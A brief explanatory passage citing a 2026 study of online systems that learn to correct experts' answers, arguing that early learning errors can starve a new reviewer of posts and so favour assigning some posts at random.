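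*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), which studies online systems that learn to correct experts' answers, notes that errors in learning the correction affect both the current prediction and which experts the system asks later. A new reviewer who starts badly may therefore receive few more posts, which is another reason to assign some at random.
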